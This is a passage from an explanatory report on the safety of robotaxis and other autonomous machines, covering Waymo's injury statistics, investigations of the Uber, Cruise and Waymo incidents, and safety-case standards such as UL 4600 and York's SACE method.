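The drop in serious injuries makes it likely that there are fewer deaths too, since many of the same crashes cause both. But this assumes that Waymo's crashes kill people in about the same proportion as human drivers' crashes do. Waymo warns that a technology could in principle cause few serious injuries and many deaths, which is why it counts the two together. It also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging,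 but the test used only crashes that human drivers had already had, and a driverless car might kill someone in a way that no human driver would.

### Unlisted hazards, new cities and new software

The low injury rates are evidence that unlisted hazards don't often injure people in these cities. Waymo also sorts its injury crashes by type. Three fit none of the named types, compared with 20 expected for human drivers, so there is no sign of a large group of strange new accidents. But a hazard that causes one death in 500 million miles could easily be absent from the record.

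The record applies less well to places where the cars haven't driven. None of the five areas has much snow, and the crash comparison doesn't cover freeways. In a new city, the evidence has to build up again, which takes longer for rare outcomes than for common ones. Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta by June 2026. It had about seven injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 56, which is convincing evidence of fewer injury crashes. It had no serious-injury crashes, which Waymo's page lists as a 100 percent reduction, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had about a 15 percent chance of having none.

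New software raises a similar problem, because Waymo combines the miles from all its releases. A fleet needs to drive about 14 million miles on a new release without a serious-injury crash to show from that release's record alone that it has fewer such crashes than human drivers. For deaths, at the 2024 national rate, it needs 250 million miles without a fatal crash. A blog post by Waymo (2026) put the total at over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet covered about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, it could gather the evidence on serious injuries in under four weeks and on deaths in about 15 months. That is far quicker than Kalra and Paddock's test fleet of 100 cars, but the public is exposed to the new software in the meantime, and another update may arrive before the 15 months are over. Waymo relies on tests and a safety case to approve each release, and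 uses the crash record afterwards to check whether that process worked.

Crash statistics leave out some harm. To match police data, Waymo's comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes one such crash on a freeway, in which an SUV trying to get around a Waymo hit a pickup truck and the truck fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a lower average risk isn't enough for safety, partly because a car that stops to avoid a crash can endanger people elsewhere. San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work. Nobody showed that any of these cases harmed a person, but a delayed fire engine can lead to a death that isn't counted in crashes per million miles.

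## 2018 to 2026: accidents that the analyses had not covered

Crash rates measure how often a machine does harm. Engineers rely on accident investigations and companies' vehicle recall reports to learn why. They can also use these documents to test the idea that analysts miss the hazards of autonomous machines because nobody could foresee them.

An event is unforeseeable if nobody could have listed it beforehand with the knowledge of the time. Designers can also leave out an event they could easily have listed, or plan for one and handle it badly. A wider search for hazards may find what designers omitted, but it does not improve how they handle hazards already on their list.

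### A pedestrian with a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was walking a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, about 400 feet from a junction, when a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed her. The road was dry and lit by street lights, and an Uber operator was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

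The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Fortune's (2019) report on the investigation. The software first classified her as a vehicle. According to Streetsblog USA (2019), it then kept changing the label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and never consistently predicted that she would move in front of the car. The investigators found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

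Smart Cities Dive reported that the system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. At an illustrative speed of 40 mph, with brakes that slow the car at 7 metres per second squared, the car would need 23 metres to stop. It would have been about 100 metres away 5.6 seconds before impact and about 21 metres away at 1.2 seconds, so full braking even then would have cut the impact speed to roughly 10 mph. But WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) explains that the automated braking was not meant to avoid an imminent collision. That left emergencies to the operator, and the NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

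People cross streets away from crosswalks every day, but the specification omitted this. The Lancaster team's zones around their excavator in 1993 would have covered Herzberg, because they applied to anything in the machine's way, whether or not the software could identify it. Uber changed its system extensively after the crash.

### Pulling over after a crash

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi, operated by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, struck her at 18.6 mph and stopped. It then drove towards the side of the road at up to 7.7 mph, dragging her about 20 feet, and she was seriously hurt.

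Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the cause. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three software errors that Exponent found. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's position wrong. As a result, the car drove on when it should have made an emergency stop.

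Pulling over makes sense after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. But with a person under the car, the manoeuvre meant to bring it to a minimal risk condition put that person in grave danger.

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car could not have predicted the first collision. That is a fair defence of the impact, but not of the dragging that followed, which closely resembles the early restart in the casting cell with a worker still inside. A HAZOP team that applied the guide word "early" to the car's departure would probably have asked who might still be in the way. The designers had foreseen collisions and provided an emergency stop, but the choice between stopping and pulling over depended on information that a collision can easily corrupt. A rule to stay still after any contact until somebody has checked would need much less information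 but would block more lanes.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise said in a statement that the DMV did so partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

### Two rules for a school bus

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around such a bus. Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles.

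Waymo's software had a rule to stop for school buses and features to keep the cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. After that release, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was holding up the bus, and drive on to clear the way while children were getting on or off. Earlier versions had contained both the rule and the features without this conflict.

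Stopping for the bus and making room for it are both good rules, but their combination became hazardous after a change to a third part of the software. In 2022, Rueß and Burton had named such interactions as a source of the semantic gap. An analyst who examined only the new prediction software might well have judged it an improvement.

Waymo's staff noticed the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then went past. They deployed a correction between 5 and 17 November so that cars no longer prioritized making way over remaining stopped. Police had issued 12 citations by then, and there were no collisions.

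Cars continued to pass school buses after the correction. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to the company's remote assistance staff, and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed the bus too.

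The November correction could not have prevented this, because the software had stopped correctly and a person then gave it the wrong answer. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations had occurred after Waymo reported the fix complete.

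### A power cut and a queue

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had prepared for dark traffic lights by designing its cars to treat them as four-way stops and sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer them. Cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion.

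A queue like this can build up quickly. Suppose the staff can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receive 5. If a power cut raises requests to 15 a minute, the backlog grows by 5 a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next will wait 15 minutes. Testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed this weakness, which appears only when many cars need help at once for the same reason. The power cut is a common cause, like the jams that undermined the casting robot's fault tree.

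In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area during the peak of the outage. In more than 96 percent of them, the car resumed driving by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, cited reports of three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. The backlog also delayed answers on the hotline Waymo provides for emergency crews, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA.

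Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. The distinction is useful because a hazard analysis of the vehicle alone would leave out the number of people answering requests. But the software generated the requests, so operations and software are hard to separate here. Waymo addressed both by giving the cars information about regional outages, so that they would send fewer requests, and by revising its emergency procedures.

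City-wide power cuts are foreseeable, and Waymo had already been through smaller ones. Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in those smaller outages. The requests became a problem as the fleet grew.

The cars contributed to gridlock again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that the manual overrides for police and firefighters reportedly "did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

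### Flood water and traffic cones

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car, but still drove into it. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Its interim remedy was to narrow the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when and where floods were likely. An advantage of limiting the domain is that it can be done quickly. Waymo made the change the same day, well before it had a permanent fix.

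Roadworks on freeways proved harder to deal with, as the incidents continued after the first recall.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and resumed on 25 June with new software |
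| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven more incidents in closed lanes | California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere |

Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that, in the May events, the software may have either failed to recognise the roadworks or given more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second explanation resembles the school-bus fault, because in both a rule meant to prevent one danger led the car into another.

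The autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The DMV still called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated entries into construction zones where people were working and a car that tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. At the end of November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over their handling of closed lanes. The interim remedy was a ban on freeway driving. A separate recall covered cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had already corrected in software.

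A rule to stay out of closed lanes works only if the car can recognise a closed lane. Waymo could rely on a ban on freeway driving because a map shows where freeways are.

### How many were unforeseeable?

For comparison, the table includes a Boeing 777 that lost thrust before landing at Heathrow in 2008, apparently because of a previously unknown kind of icing. That icing is a better candidate for an unforeseeable hazard than any of the 2018 to 2026 accidents.

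| Event | What the design relied on | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Pedestrians use crosswalks, and the operator watches the road | Foreseeable but omitted |
| Cruise, 2023 | The software can tell what the car has hit and where | Foreseen but mishandled |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Making way for a bus never conflicts with stopping for it | Bus foreseen, conflict between rules omitted |
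| Waymo and a school bus, January 2026 | The remote agent answers correctly | Foreseen but mishandled |
| San Francisco power cut, 2025 | Only a few cars need help at once | Dark signals foreseen, size of the queue omitted |
| Waymo and flood water, 2026 | Slowing down is enough | Foreseen but mishandled |
| Waymo and freeway roadworks, 2026 | The software recognises closed lanes and puts avoiding them first | Foreseen but mishandled |
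| Boeing 777, Heathrow, 2008 | Engineers know the ways ice can form in fuel | Unforeseeable |

The only unforeseeable case began in the fuel system of a conventional airliner flown by human pilots. The other seven involved autonomous cars on open streets, and all of them arose in situations that would be familiar to an experienced driver. These cases fit poorly with the 2010 argument, which relied mostly on situations nobody could foresee.

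The events fit the other half of that argument better. An analyst could easily have listed "stopped school bus", but would have struggled to predict what the car would do beside one after the next software release. However, Waymo's engineers changed the prediction software before release, and it did not change itself in operation, so a wider set of repeat tests might have caught the conflict.

Several cases involved fallbacks: Uber's operator, Cruise's pull-over, and Waymo's remote staff and reportedly also its manual override. Designers add a fallback partly to deal with whatever the analysis has missed, so a flaw in it can weaken protection against many hazards at once, including unlisted ones. A fallback therefore needs at least as thorough an analysis as normal driving, particularly of the conditions in which the car will use it. After a collision the sensors may be damaged or blocked,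 and in a power cut the remote staff will be busy.

Someone who considers these incidents unforeseeable could reply that "roadworks" is too broad a class. The Phoenix cars missed signs on a ramp, while the Bay Area cars went between cones in the next lane. Perhaps every closure differs enough from the last to be new to the software, which would make roadworks a heavy tail of the kind Koopman described. That could explain why a fix failed to prevent the next incident. It is a reasonable account of the failures to recognise a closure, but it doesn't explain the cars that put avoiding other hazards ahead of staying out of a closed lane. It would also mean that the difficulty lay in recognising a hazard everyone knew about, rather than in foreseeing it.

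Not every accident reveals a gap in the analysis. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck and slightly injured a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA opened an inquiry. A child running out from behind a parked vehicle is a familiar road hazard, and a car can respond well to a hazard its designers foresaw and still have too little room to stop.

### Hindsight and missing reports

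Hindsight can make an accident seem easy to foresee, so it is fairer to judge by evidence from before the event. Waymo's software already had a response to dark signals, deep water and school buses, so somebody had clearly foreseen those situations. Whether Uber should have foreseen a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk is more a matter of judgement, although pedestrians often do this.

Almost any accident can also be called foreseeable or unforeseeable, depending on how broadly an investigator describes it. "A person is under the car" is an obvious entry for a hazard list, but "another car throws a pedestrian into our path from one car length ahead, and the software misjudges the point of contact" is not. The broad description is fairer for judging an analysis, because analysts work with classes of accident, but Cruise's engineers could reasonably object that it would not have told them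 which sensor error to fix.

The available cases are also a poor sample. Austin's school buses have cameras that record vehicles passing them illegally, so the 19 violations the school district counted were unusually easy to document. School Transportation News reported that NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before the one that prompted its inquiry, given how many miles the cars were driving. San Francisco's agencies told the state that their records could not fully show how the cars had affected emergency crews during the power cut.

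Companies write or commission much of what is published about their own failures. Waymo wrote the explanations in its recall reports, and Cruise chose and paid the firms that reviewed its crash. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that the law firm's review documented Cruise's internal discussions at length but included nothing about those at General Motors, which was also the firm's client. Press coverage of such reviews may be unreliable too. Luu, who published notes on the same review, read five news stories about it and suspected that four of the writers had not read the review.

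Recall reports probably also over-represent foreseeable hazards. To file one, a company has to describe a defect and propose a remedy, which is easiest for a fault that has happened several times and has a familiar name. A strange event that happens once and hurts nobody may never lead to a recall. These cases are good evidence that foreseeable gaps are common in robotaxis, but they don't show how many unforeseeable ones remain. They are even weaker evidence about household robots, because people have studied the dangers of streets for a century but have hardly begun to study what a robot might do in a kitchen.

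## 2020 to 2026: safety cases that allow for unknown hazards

After most of the robotaxi failures of 2018 to 2026, engineers changed the cars, their software or the places they could go. A conventional safety case makes little provision for such changes, because developers finish it before release. Under several standards and methods published since 2020, the developer must still find and deal with as many hazards as possible, but must also explain how anyone would notice a missed hazard and what would happen next.

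### Prompts instead of a finished list

The best-known example is UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles that UL, an American standards organisation, developed with Philip Koopman and first published in 2020. It requires a safety case but leaves the technology and the design process to the developer. It contains hundreds of pages of "prompt elements", or points to consider, to help identify hazards. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) that these range from mandatory to recommended, and that some are pitfalls to avoid.

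The third edition of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) calls its prompt lists "non-exhaustive" and describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. Developers are expected to add whatever matters for their vehicle and its surroundings.

Like any checklist, the prompts may leave something out, but they cover services and support processes as well as the vehicle. A robotaxi company would therefore have to consider its remote staff. In the San Francisco power cut, a backlog of requests to Waymo's remote staff left its cars stranded. UL 4600 sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, so the developer has to decide what "safe enough" means.

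### Working through an indicator

UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators (SPIs) to deal with whatever the prompts miss. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), a post on Koopman's Safe Autonomy blog, defines an SPI as a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. The smoothness of a car's cornering is not normally an SPI, because no safety claim depends on it. A camera's rate of missed pedestrians isn't one either until somebody sets a threshold for it in the safety case.

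Suppose the park shuttle has a camera and a laser scanner. Its safety case includes the claim that the camera misses at most one in 1,000 pedestrians within 20 metres. To check this, the shuttles record every pedestrian the scanner detects but the camera misses. The process might go like this, with invented figures.

1. In three months, the scanners detect 200,000 pedestrians. The cameras miss 340 of them, when the claim allows 200. That is far too many to put down to chance, so the claim is false, although nobody has been hurt.
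2. The operator lowers the shuttles' top speed the same day, so that they need less distance to stop.
3. Engineers look for a cause. They find that 190 of the misses happened when low sun was shining on wet paving. The shuttles passed only 10,000 pedestrians in those conditions, so the cameras missed 1.9 percent of them. In all other conditions the rate was 150 in 190,000, or 0.08 percent.
4. The developer removes low sun on wet paving from the operational design domain and rewrites the claim: "Except in low sun on wet paving, the camera misses no more than one in 1,000 of the pedestrians within 20 metres."
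5. The revised case also needs a new claim, that the shuttles stop running when those conditions arise, with its own indicator. Once the engineers have evidence for both claims, the operator restores the old speed.

The analysts had allowed wet paving and low sun separately but never considered them together. The indicator still revealed the problem because it measured how often the camera failed, regardless of whether the analysts had listed the cause.

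Ratiu and colleagues group the possible responses in the same way: revise the safety case, restrict operation or change the system. Restrictions can range from reducing speed to grounding the whole fleet.

### When the indicators show nothing wrong

An SPI can disprove a claim but not prove it. The shuttle's records include only pedestrians whom the scanner detected, so the count doesn't change if both sensors classify a person lying on the path as part of the ground. Ratiu and colleagues also point out that a large safety case has too many claims for developers to attach an indicator to each.

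UL 4600 therefore doesn't allow developers to rely only on lagging indicators, such as crashes, which record harm after it has happened. They also need leading indicators, such as missed detections, which may give a warning beforehand. Ratiu and colleagues propose additional checks on the indicators themselves, including one that looks for losses that occurred without a warning from any lower-level indicator. If a shuttle runs over the person on the path while all its leading indicators are within their limits, the developer needs better indicators. The check is sensible, but Ratiu and colleagues have yet to validate it, and it can reveal a gap in the indicators only after someone has been harmed.

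*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) applies the same idea to fault trees. Engineers estimate how often each cause will occur, then compare the estimates with measurements from operation. In the casting cell, they would count how often the gate opened. If someone taped a magnet over the switch, the count would drop to almost zero, which should prompt an inspection. But the engineers would notice the drop only if they had set a lower threshold as well as an upper one, and it is easy to forget that a low count can also signal a problem.

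### York's eight stages

SACE, the University of York's method for autonomous systems, first appeared in July 2022 and concentrates on the work before release. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) issued version 1.1, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, in July 2026, mainly to revise the method's last stage.

| Stage | What the developer does |
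|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Defines what the system may do by itself, where, and in which scenarios |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Looks for dangerous interactions and decisions |
| 3. Safe operating concept | States how the system must behave to deal with them |
| 4. Safety requirements | Divides those rules among the parts of the system |
| 5. Design | Justifies the design choices |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Finds and controls failures that the design could introduce |
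| 7. Operation out of context | Keeps risk low when the system leaves its intended conditions |
| 8. Verification | Tests and analyses whether the requirements are met |

In stage 2, the developer lists the things the system may interact with, including those unrelated to its job, as the Bristol team recommended. The developer then finds each point where the system must decide something and compares the real situation, the system's belief about it and the available choices. For the kitchen robot holding a plastic bowl next to the stove, the comparison might look like this.

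| Stove | Robot's belief | If it puts the bowl on the stove | If it keeps holding the bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Hot | Fumes or fire | Safe |
| Hot | Cold | Fumes or fire | Safe, by luck |
| Cold | Hot | Safe for now | Safe, but the job is unfinished |
| Cold | Cold | Safe for now | Safe, but the job is unfinished |

The hazardous scenario is that the robot puts the bowl on a hot stove. York leaves the robot's belief about the stove out of the definition because it is only a possible cause. This is useful because a robot can recognise a hot stove correctly and still make a bad choice. Someone still has to decide that the stove's temperature matters. The table also describes a single moment, so the developer needs another scenario for a person who turns on the stove later.

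Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can specify every scenario on an urban street. They ask developers for a separate argument justifying confidence in the list of scenarios, and for systems that can adapt safely to surprises. Yet the template, like McDermid and colleagues' account, still includes a claim of completeness, that "all hazardous scenarios" have been identified. The accompanying text uses "sufficiently identified", which a developer could honestly defend.

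The top claim, that the system is sufficiently safe "throughout its entire operational life", has a similar problem because SACE covers only work done before deployment. To support the claim for long, a developer would also need to monitor the system after deployment, using something like UL 4600's indicators.

### Beyond the boundary

York's template divides the top claim into two parts, that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and that it remains safe outside it. Stage 7 supports the second part. It covers a system that is still acting autonomously after leaving its context, perhaps because the weather changed suddenly, the boundary was vague or nobody was available to take over. For the shuttle, which is allowed to run in rain of up to 10 mm/h, Stage 7 might go as follows.

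1. The developer describes the conditions outside the domain and looks for hazards there. Heavy rain could lengthen the stopping distance, blur the camera's view and flood the path. York doesn't expect this description to be exhaustive, since people can analyse only what they can imagine.
2. The developer decides how the shuttle will recognise the boundary. If it has no rain gauge, the speed of its automatic wipers could serve as a substitute, with a threshold safely below 10 mm/h. The developer considers what would happen if the shuttle recognised the boundary too late, mistook it, or held on to an old reading for too long. These checks apply both on the way out of the domain and on the way back in. In showery weather, a shuttle that reacted to every reading could keep stopping and starting.
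3. The developer examines changes between four states, since the shuttle can be inside or outside the domain and driving itself or not. Resuming autonomous driving inside the domain is normal. Starting it outside should never happen.
4. The developer chooses a strategy that minimises risk outside the domain. An underwater vehicle that has gone too deep can rise, but the shuttle can't stop the rain. It might drive slowly to a shelter, or pull off the path if there is no flood water beside it.
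5. Tests, simulations or other checks then have to show that the shuttle carries out this strategy.

Handing control to a person may be part of the strategy, but according to York's guidance, a driver can need about 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over. At 70 mph, a car travels about 1.1 kilometres in that time.

Stage 7 thoroughly covers conditions that somebody has thought to limit, but it helps less with a condition missing from the description of the domain. Koopman and Widen give the example of software trained on too few people in yellow clothing, which might not recognise a construction worker directing traffic, or even recognise that the worker is a person. A car could meet this worker without leaving its domain, as with Volvo's kangaroos.

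### Redefining safety

Koopman and Widen want the definition of safety to cover gaps in the requirements. ISO 21448 already deals with incomplete specifications, but it assumes that developers can make them complete enough before release. Koopman and Widen doubt that developers can do this when rare hazards form a heavy tail. They define safety engineering as work that continues throughout a system's life and includes feedback from the field, which makes managing the gaps after deployment part of the job.

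They also drop the words "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case. A human pilot is supposed to keep an aircraft out of weather it can't handle, but an autonomous vehicle usually has to enforce its own limits. Its developer therefore can't treat everything outside those limits as somebody else's responsibility.

A system is acceptable under their definition if it meets a set of safety constraints, only one of which is low overall risk. Suppose a region has 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians. Automated cars halve the average risk, cutting total deaths to 50, but pedestrian deaths double to 40. A separate limit on pedestrian deaths would rule this out.

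Stakeholders could also leave something off the list of constraints. Koopman and Widen accept that designers can't foresee every requirement, including those that future court decisions will create. But a limit on pedestrian deaths applies whatever causes them, so a list of constraints may protect people better than a list of causes, even if both are incomplete.

### What law and standards ask for in late 2026

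Older functional safety standards were a poor fit for autonomous machines. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, explain that developers use tables in these standards to select the measures needed to reach each integrity level. At the strictest level, a safety function may fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but machine-learning classifiers typically get between one in ten and one in 1,000 cases wrong. Not every wrong label is dangerous, but no established table links methods of training classifiers to integrity levels. Adler and Klaes therefore recommend that developers argue for their chosen measures case by case.

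On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted an international regulation for fully driverless systems that requires a safety case and a safety management system (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The management system must be audited and cover the vehicle's full life cycle (UN News, 2026). The January draft required a system to be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs).

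Once a new UN regulation is adopted, governments have six months to object, so this one was not yet in force at the beginning of December 2026. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a companion text for countries with a different approval system takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), known as ISO/TS 5083, gives developers guidance on the safety case, on criteria for acceptable risk and on monitoring vehicles in use. It is a technical specification, not a law, and it exempts systems that were already in operation or development when it was published in April 2025. ISO marked it for revision that December.

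Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The Act also provides for monitoring of authorised vehicles and for inspectors to investigate incidents. As of June 2025, the government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

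For factory and household machines, the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 replaces the Machinery Directive from January 2027. It addresses machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, such as a robot that goes on learning after its sale. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include any hazards from intended changes in the machine's behaviour that are foreseeable when it goes on the market. This requirement covers a kitchen robot that learns to put things down faster, but it is much less clear whether it covers a robot that learns something its maker never intended.

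### Foreseeable hazards and all hazards

The word "foreseeable" limits a manufacturer's legal duty. UL 4600 similarly limits the misuse it covers to what is "reasonably foreseeable". A developer that has dealt with every reasonably foreseeable hazard may have met its legal duty, but the machine can still hurt somebody in a way that no competent analyst would have predicted. The icing suspected in the Heathrow accident would be an example. In a safety case, "we have controlled all reasonably foreseeable hazards" is therefore a weaker claim than "the machine is safe enough".

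Companies have a reason to blur this distinction after an accident. Koopman and Widen write that the company whose robotaxi dragged a pedestrian tried to portray the event as a freak accident that could not have been foreseen. They argue that moving a car without first finding the person it has just hit is highly problematic.

Monitoring narrows the gap over time, because a hazard is hard to call unforeseeable once it has occurred. Monitoring also adds to a manufacturer's duties as its fleet encounters more hazards.

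### Who bears the risk while developers learn

The most serious objection to this approach is that the missing hazards may be discovered through injuries to people in the street, who have little say in the matter. Hawkins and colleagues note that the engineers who judge whether a car's risk is acceptable are often not the people exposed to it. Exposure can also be uneven. Koopman and Widen report that 11 of the San Francisco fire department's 74 robotaxi incidents occurred around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district that is also one of the busiest for emergency calls.

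Wagner and Carlan reply that conclusive proof before release is unrealistic. They favour "positive trust balance", which Koopman and Wagner proposed in 2020. It bases the decision to release on testing, careful engineering, a good safety culture and a commitment to respond to feedback. They also warn developers not to accept poor quality at release because later updates will fix it. But a reader has to take the safety culture partly on trust. Wagner and Carlan also work for a company that sells help with safety cases of this kind.

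Staged release is a more concrete protection. Suppose a hidden fault injures one person per million miles, each car drives 150 miles a day, and engineers need two weeks after the first injury to find and fix the fault. A fleet of 3,000 cars can expect its first injury after about two days, and six more while the engineers work. A fleet of 20 cars can expect its first injury after about 11 months, and would probably have no more before the repair. Both fleets can expect the first injury after the same number of miles, so starting small mainly prevents the injuries that would follow it.

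Some hazards, however, appear only in large fleets, as Waymo's queue of requests did. Developers can also begin with safety drivers or on quieter routes, which might spare even the first person from harm, but the record is then weaker evidence of safety on the busier streets that come later.

Stopping rules specify when the evidence is bad enough to restrict or ground a fleet. The post on Koopman's blog discusses a budget of one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. Suppose a fleet has one such incident in its first 20 million kilometres. A fleet exactly on budget would have an 18 percent chance of at least one incident by then, and about a 2 percent chance of at least two, so a single incident doesn't show that the claim is false. A rule that grounds the fleet after the second incident would rarely stop a safe fleet, but the fleet would keep running after the first incident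 and could hurt someone else. For severe harm, it seems better to pause after the first incident and accept some false alarms. UL 4600 leaves that choice to the developer, who loses money whenever the fleet is idle.

A different reply is to compare the machine with human performance, because people also die when a safer machine is kept off the road. Waymo's injury record makes this a strong argument for its present service. The argument is much weaker for a new kind of machine, which has no record yet. A household robot may also have no suitable human benchmark. Fire statistics can show how often people leave things on stoves, but a robot might rarely do that and still create dangers that careful people don't.

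### Do safety cases find errors?

A developer who sets out to argue that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists this confirmation bias among three problems that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson has identified. The other two are writing the safety case when it is too late to change the design much, and treating the case as paperwork.

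The best-known example is the RAF's Nimrod XV230, which was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers" and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". He also concluded that preparing it with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss, which supports the use of safety cases in principle.

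Accident reviews are a biased source of evidence on this question because they examine safety cases that failed, whereas a safety case that led an engineer to correct a design may leave no public record. A better test would be to give separate teams the same design with planted errors, ask only some of them to write a safety case, and count the errors each team finds.

Hawkins proposes changing how people write safety arguments. After adding each layer of claims, the writers look for ways it could be wrong and deal with those challenges before continuing. Independent reviewers later examine the result. Hawkins illustrates the method with an insulin pump. The method is reasonable, but this example can't show whether writers who challenge their own claims find more errors than those who don't.

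Safety performance indicators could provide some of the missing evidence. If a developer recorded whether a leading indicator had crossed its threshold before each incident, outsiders could see how often the safety case had given a useful warning. They would also need to know how often the indicators raised false alarms, since a company could otherwise improve its score by setting every threshold too low.

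## 2023 to 2026: general-purpose models as controllers

The kitchen robot that Ertle and colleagues proposed in 2010 chose among a few actions, and engineers wrote most of its safety principles. A newer robot may use a general-purpose model to make its decisions. Such a model is trained on large amounts of text, images or recorded movement, and people direct it with ordinary instructions. The same model might also write software or manage a calendar.

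The 2010 argument was that the analyst has neither a definable environment nor a predefined set of functions to examine. General-purpose models strengthen both parts of it. A park shuttle has one job, so its developer can at least describe the park. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what customers will ask it to do, or therefore which environments to describe.

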